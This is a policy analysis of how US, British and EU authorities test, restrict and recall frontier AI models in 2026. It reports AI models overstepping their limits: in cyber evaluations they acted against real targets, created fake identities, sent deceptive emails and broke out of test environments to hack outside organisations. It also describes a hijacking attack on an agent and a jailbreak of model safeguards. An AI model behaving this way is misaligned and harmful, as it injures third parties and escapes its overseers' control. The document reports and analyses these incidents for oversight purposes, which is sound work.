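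In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws by attacking the released version, so the case supports continued testing after launch at least as much as testing before it.

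AISI seems to have been more productive than CAISI recently. According to Transformer, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. However, public cards might omit anything CAISI found in a classified setting.

AISI has also had trouble with its own tests. In cyber evaluations in July 2026, it deliberately gave models internet access and turned off the main filters against cyber misuse. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The models created fake GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. AISI said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so the 17-to-2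 split is weak evidence about which model is safer. Its researchers do not fully understand why the models moved on to real targets. AISI is now building network controls and real-time monitoring, which it probably should have had before running these tests.

### The executive order of June 2026

The White House had planned to sign Executive Order 14409 on 21 May 2026 but postponed the ceremony over worries that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's review window from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The shelved draft was otherwise nearly identical, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

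The text in the Federal Register gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process. The NSA's director uses this process to designate covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers, with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
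2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the model is released to partners. If a company then gave partners two months with the model before releasing it publicly, officials could see it about three months before the public did. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still meet the order's terms.

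The designation covers only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would not qualify, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to test it. The order gives the Commerce Department a consulting role, through the director of NIST, but does not mention CAISI.

The clause against mandatory licensing limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorises, so it does not stop officials from using other laws. A later section also preserves agencies' existing authority. Ten days after the order came out, the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The law firm Skadden had already advised clients, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

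### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

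Public information about the framework's contents comes mostly from anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. The framework also says that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single agency in charge.

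Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers would then see roughly what customers will get, but a developer that learns of a serious problem three weeks before launch has little time to retrain the model and a strong incentive to add a filter instead. The framework would reportedly also limit employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would also restrict internal deployment, which an ordinary check at release does not do.

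Critics on several sides objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, wants a civilian agency to run the arrangement. Smaller developers and open-model companies told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models.

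The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued four agencies to obtain the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the programme (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train models to do well or badly on the government's hacking benchmarks if it published them. But that doesn't justify hiding who conducts the review, how long it takes or what officials may ask a company to do afterwards.

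### The request about British testers

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". According to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

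Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The company said that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was working with the government to widen access, including abroad, as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether AISI also went without any OpenAI models. The public version of Anthropic's model, Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards, so testing it would be a poor substitute for testing Mythos 5.1.

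The request fits the June order, which puts the American government ahead of other trusted partners. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It makes some sense to let the country with the most exposed systems go first, but AISI, which had recently found flaws that other testers overlooked, then gets less time with a model before release, or none. Anthropic was formally free to refuse, but it had just been through a fight over export controls and so had good reason to agree.

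### The September accord

Five days later, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The accord describes itself as voluntary and "morally binding". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to guard against cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to technical systems. Outside assessors would check this work and report to independent board committees, which would make sure the company fixed any shortcomings.

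The independent auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A model could meet that standard and still be too dangerous to release. The audit reports go to the company's board, and the published accounts of the accord mention no right for officials to see them.

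In early October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. But by 8 November, when ABC News published *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the administration had still not explained how it would monitor compliance with the accord.

### Where voluntary access stops

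Under voluntary testing, CAISI has evaluated state-of-the-art models before their release, and companies have fixed flaws that government testers found. Developers have their own reasons to cooperate when testers find a security bug, because a fix costs little and leaving the bug in place is embarrassing. There is much less evidence about how developers respond to findings that would be expensive to act on. No published case shows a developer cancelling a release because CAISI or AISI told it that a model was too capable. There may have been no such finding, or the companies and governments involved may have kept it quiet.

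The published parts of the American arrangements contain no standard linking a test result to a consequence, such as a delay or a restricted release, so outsiders cannot tell what should follow from a given result. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took it offline, but Transformer found that the evaluation had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and advisers made that decision among themselves. A voluntary tester has no power to stop a release it thinks dangerous, and it can also have little say when others in government decide to stop one.

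Access can also end through no fault of the tester, as happened to AISI with Mythos 5.1. A developer that expects poor results can give the tester less time or an earlier version of the model, or leave the arrangement.

CAISI is weak even for a voluntary body. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and half of a two-year, $10 million loan brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times that, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. So some of CAISI's trouble comes from a lack of money and political standing, which a legal power to block models would not fix by itself.

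The White House removed CAISI director Collin Burns in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, and the head of NIST has been filling in. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. ABC News quotes critics who fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

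No statute defines CAISI's responsibilities, so an administration can sideline it without asking Congress. Testing was still voluntary in mid-November, when Representative Josh Gottheimer called for mandatory reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

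## The American orders and requests of June 2026 on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the American government used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models that it had already released. It also asked OpenAI to hold back an unreleased model, and OpenAI agreed. The voluntary framework that President Trump had ordered on 2 June did not exist yet.

Much of what the public knows about the first case comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to go public and had good reason to play down the problem. The administration gave its side in social media posts, anonymous remarks to reporters and testimony at a budget hearing in July.

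### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like their successors, they were the same model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, and a few Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, Britain's AISI, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

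It is less clear what the government had said about the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had notified officials several times and they did not object. Demir (2026) relays a stronger claim, also from an unnamed source, that the government had approved the deployment. No law required approval, so any clearance was informal.

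On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the White House that users could get round Fable's safeguards (NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

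Officials then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The best-known detail of that Friday, a 90-minute deadline, comes from one unnamed source. According to that account, which Demir also repeats, officials called at 1 pm Eastern time, cited a national security threat without giving details, and told the company to pull the models or face licensing restrictions. The deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm, and the formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm.

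Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

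### Lifting the order, and the conditions

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The representatives asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access and by what criteria.

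On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter in which he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for another four days. This makes some sense because officials could vet a short list of organisations but would have to rely on Fable's filters to prevent misuse by everyone else.

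The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by the company, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before others find them
- to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
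- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes that passage and notes that his letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls and does not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm has a stake in the argument because it represented a customer that sued over the order, but its description of the letter's terms agrees with the press reports.

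In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic publicly promised more: to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to assign staff to help government testers, and to set aside computing power for joint research. These promises give officials much of what a law on pre-release access would require, but they bind only Anthropic, which made them while the government still controlled whether it could sell its best product.

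### Export control law and a model that never leaves the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive civilian goods, software and technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system, normally by publishing regulations that apply to everyone. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain future transactions.

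BIS has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that, unlike licence applications, such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

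Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for this power. The second is a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That risk is a reasonable worry with a model that is very good at hacking, but it is an odd basis for blocking ordinary Canadian users.

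Under the regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". If an American company shows such technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that it could also apply to Anthropic's customers, for example if a firm's internal software passes a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

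A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user gets neither, only answers from a model whose weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

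One argument for the government's position is that a foreign laboratory could acquire some of Fable's abilities through distillation, without obtaining its weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak under the existing rules. The regulations do not treat showing someone a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

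Rozenshtein (2026) offers the government a better theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Some hacking tools are controlled, so a model's instructions for building one might count as technology, and any such instructions would clearly go to the user. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. On this theory, he would also need to show that Anthropic's filters let such answers through, which was the point in dispute.

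Export law fits the weights themselves best. A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, but it would have shut out some of Anthropic's foreign researchers, who might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects on practical grounds that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is a good argument about software that people download, but it applies poorly to Fable, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the company cut off access worldwide within hours.

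It is unsettled whether any of this was lawful, partly because the export statute sharply limits what courts can review. The statute (text on GovInfo) exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. With narrow exceptions, BIS does not have to take public comments before acting, and a company cannot challenge a decision in court under that act as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. It can still argue that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. So Anthropic could have gone to court over whether access is an export, but would have had much more trouble arguing that Fable was not dangerous enough to justify the order.

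In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal advisory body on administrative procedure, recommended that Congress repeal the version of this exemption in an earlier export law. It thought court review could be designed to respect foreign policy and national security.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, according to The Next Web (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so the lawsuit did not settle whether such an order is legal.

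### How dangerous was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concluded that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable's filters block as a precaution, and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

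The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had been the White House's lead on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amodei refused when they asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that officials imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once the company had patched the flaw, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He said the bypass gave access to a working cyberweapon. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of "begging them" to cooperate, as cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

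In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and had never refused a fix. Both accounts could be partly right. Amodei may have declined to withdraw a product over a claim he had not been able to check, and officials may have taken that as a refusal to deal with the problem.

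Sacks may also have left out a reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects it to a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would explain much better than a bypass of Fable why the government used a rule about foreign military intelligence. But the claim comes from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

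In the fullest explanation on the record, Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, though Transformer found that CAISI's evaluation had little influence on the decision.

Officials had some grounds for alarm regardless of the details of the Amazon report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable was the same model with filters added. An outside team had got past those filters, at least in part, within days of the launch. On Friday afternoon, nobody in government could be sure how much further a hostile expert would get using the same approach. Anthropic said that evening that other public models could find the same flaws, but it did not publish its fuller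 comparison until 30 June.

Anthropic responded with a new filter, trained with the government's involvement, that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the filter may have changed which model answers more than it changed what a user can find out. Its high success rate against one known technique is also weak evidence that it would block techniques nobody has reported.

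According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This favourable verdict came from the government's own testers, but the company they were testing reported it. The verdict is awkward for the government because it covers the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

### Added risk or dangerous capability

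The two sides disagreed about both the facts and what would justify an order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards. Under an incremental-risk standard, the government acts only if a model lets an adversary do materially more than other available tools allow. A capability-based standard has it act whenever the model has a dangerous ability, even if other available tools have it too.

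Anthropic defended Fable by arguing that it added little incremental risk. If attackers can switch to GPT-5.5, blocking Fable averts little harm, so under the decision rule officials need a higher probability of danger to justify a block. If a block would avert only $1 billion of harm, and holding back a safe model also costs $1 billion, officials should block the model only once they think it is at least as likely to be dangerous as safe.

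The incremental standard keeps controls rare, but it is hard to apply. Officials have to know what every other model can do, including foreign ones, and the result depends on which task they use to compare them. Shortly after the shutdown, a security firm claimed that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had matched Mythos. Kahn (2026) doubts this in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*. He writes that several models can spot many of the same flaws, but Mythos can also chain flaws together into a working attack without help. Anthropic's comparison is similarly limited because it covers what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, and a more determined attacker might have got more.

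Small increases in risk can also add up. If every developer compares its new model with the one a competitor released last month, no single release adds much risk, but the models available to the public could go from harmless to very dangerous within a couple of years.

A capability-based standard avoids both difficulties, since officials need to test only the model in question. Hoefer also takes seriously the argument that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. If officials had applied this standard consistently in June, they would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 too. They restricted neither, which suggests that they were not following the standard strictly, or that something besides the models' abilities mattered. Some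 observers suspected hostility towards Anthropic, given its dispute with the Pentagon.

The incremental standard seems better for deciding whether to withdraw a model, provided officials compare the model with what was available a year or two earlier as well as with last month's releases. The capability-based standard makes more sense for deciding whether to test one, because a false alarm there does much less harm.

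### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the Fable shutdown. In the week of 22 June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to release the model to a small group of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June. According to an unnamed source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

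The same article gives "Mythos-like" capability as the reason for the request. Unlike the order against Fable, this request could be defended under either standard. The public then had no access to any Mythos-class model, so releasing one would have been dangerous in itself and would also have made a new capability available. OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the strongest version found bugs and some building blocks for attacks in Chromium and Firefox, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The model fell short of Critical, OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability.

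Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's public wording was milder, describing partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". This could mean that OpenAI told the government about the partners as a courtesy, that the government could veto them, or something in between.

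OpenAI agreed to the arrangement because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, but it objected publicly that such a process keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners, and should not become the long-term default. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in selling the model, but its point about defenders is fair.

OpenAI may have had little freedom to refuse. A source in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* says Washington cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. Anthropic's two models were offline that week, so OpenAI could see what might follow even without an explicit threat.

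CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told reporters that the administration had approved the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone make release decisions. A week earlier, Lutnick had posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

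The delay lasted only two weeks, and it did some of what a limited release is supposed to do. Officials got more time to test OpenAI's model, and some companies got it early. If the model had turned out to be more dangerous than OpenAI's own tests suggested, the extra time could have been very useful.

### Were the speed and secrecy justified?

The best case for the government is that it had no better tool. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, whereas a public rule takes months and an attacker with a working jailbreak needs only days. Publishing the government's full reasoning could also have taught people how to repeat the bypass. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* takes a similar view. It treats the order as a disputed safety intervention carried out with the wrong instrument, and its reach to all foreigners as a side effect of using export law.

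This justifies a quick first order, if officials believed the danger was serious, but it does much less to justify the rest. Lutnick could have told Anthropic in writing what the problem was without telling the public, which would have let the company start on a fix sooner. Officials could also have published the standard they were applying without describing any jailbreak. They had less reason to hurry with GPT-5.6, because it had not been released and the government had known about it for weeks.

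The lack of a deadline mattered in both cases. Lutnick's order would have stayed in force until officials acted, so delay harmed Anthropic and its customers a great deal and the department very little. OpenAI had no date for a broad release either, only Altman's hope that it would come a couple of weeks after the preview. An emergency order that expired after, say, 14 days unless officials renewed it with written reasons would have taken effect just as quickly on 12 June.

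It was also unclear whom a company should appeal to. The order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department and the request to OpenAI from the White House, and companies were confused about which agency was directing policy, according to Egypt Independent's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. That may work for a company valued at over $900 billion, but a small developer would probably not get a meeting with the commerce secretary.

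Mayer Brown suggests a middle course within export law, in which BIS would define the models of concern by technical parameters and put them in an existing holding category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then at least know which models were covered. Kessler testified in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the path in the June order. That path is formally voluntary, but a developer deciding whether to take it has to consider what happened to Fable.

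## The European Union's power to evaluate, restrict and recall models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, contains most of the powers that American officials improvised in June 2026. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a developer's documents, test a model itself and require the developer to withdraw it. But a developer that has done its own assessment can put a frontier model on sale without prior approval, and the model stays on sale unless the Commission acts.

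### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This threshold is a tenth of the general one in President Biden's 2023 order. The rules cover any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

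*Article 52*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies usually know the size of a training run in advance, so the Commission can receive this notice months before release. The Commission then learns that a large model is coming, but not what the model can do. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. According to its guidance, the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as evaluation results, the number of users and access to tools.

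Under Article 55, the developer of a model in this class must evaluate it (including with red-team tests), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks that developers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European rules are much broader than the American designation of covered frontier models, which is based only on cyber abilities.

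### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act does not specify what makes a good evaluation. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, provides much of that detail. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

Signatories send two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. One is a framework describing how the company assesses risk and what results would trigger stronger safeguards. The other is a Model Report for each model, containing the evaluation results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets both unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

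The Model Report is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. Officials may therefore receive the full results on the day of release, or about three weeks later. They see more than readers of the public system card do, but the Code doesn't guarantee them time to study the results before customers start using the model. They may learn some things earlier through the "technical compliance dialogues" that the Commission has held with developers since 2025.

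The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act still binds companies that have not signed, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

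### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission's first formal power, under *Article 91*, is to demand the records that the Act makes developers keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Either way, it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

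The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand a model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. These formal powers go far beyond what CAISI or AISI can insist on.

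Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk if the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The only standard the text sets for a recall is the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

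These requests have legal force because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the 15 million euro maximum applies only to developers with a turnover below 500 million euros. The Commission can fine a developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

The Commission can also act more quickly by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, which is the closest the Commission comes to a power to block a release in advance. To order them, it needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning evidence that establishes a breach unless the developer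 rebuts it.

### Hearings and courts

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see every document the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, apart from internal papers, if they do not pass on what they read. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years.

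For other measures, Article 94 refers to the EU's general law on product inspections, which requires officials to give reasons and normally to allow the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, they can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Interim measures are urgent by definition, so a model may well be taken off the market before its developer can respond.

A developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. The EU's courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. It is less clear whether a developer could challenge a recall request immediately or would first have to refuse it and be fined.

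Even so, a developer in this position is much better able to contest a decision than Anthropic was on 12 June. The Commission would have to name a breach or a risk, disclose its evidence and defend its decision before judges who are allowed to review it.

### The agents that left their test environments

The first serious test of these powers came from incidents during the developers' own model evaluations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that two models had generated more than 700 agents that joined in the attack. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that should have had no contact with real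 systems.

Officials said both companies had told the Commission before going public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report about a German website that its agents had taken over in the spring and turned into a bulletin board for other agents (Reuters, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test by guessing login details that it treated as within the scope of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

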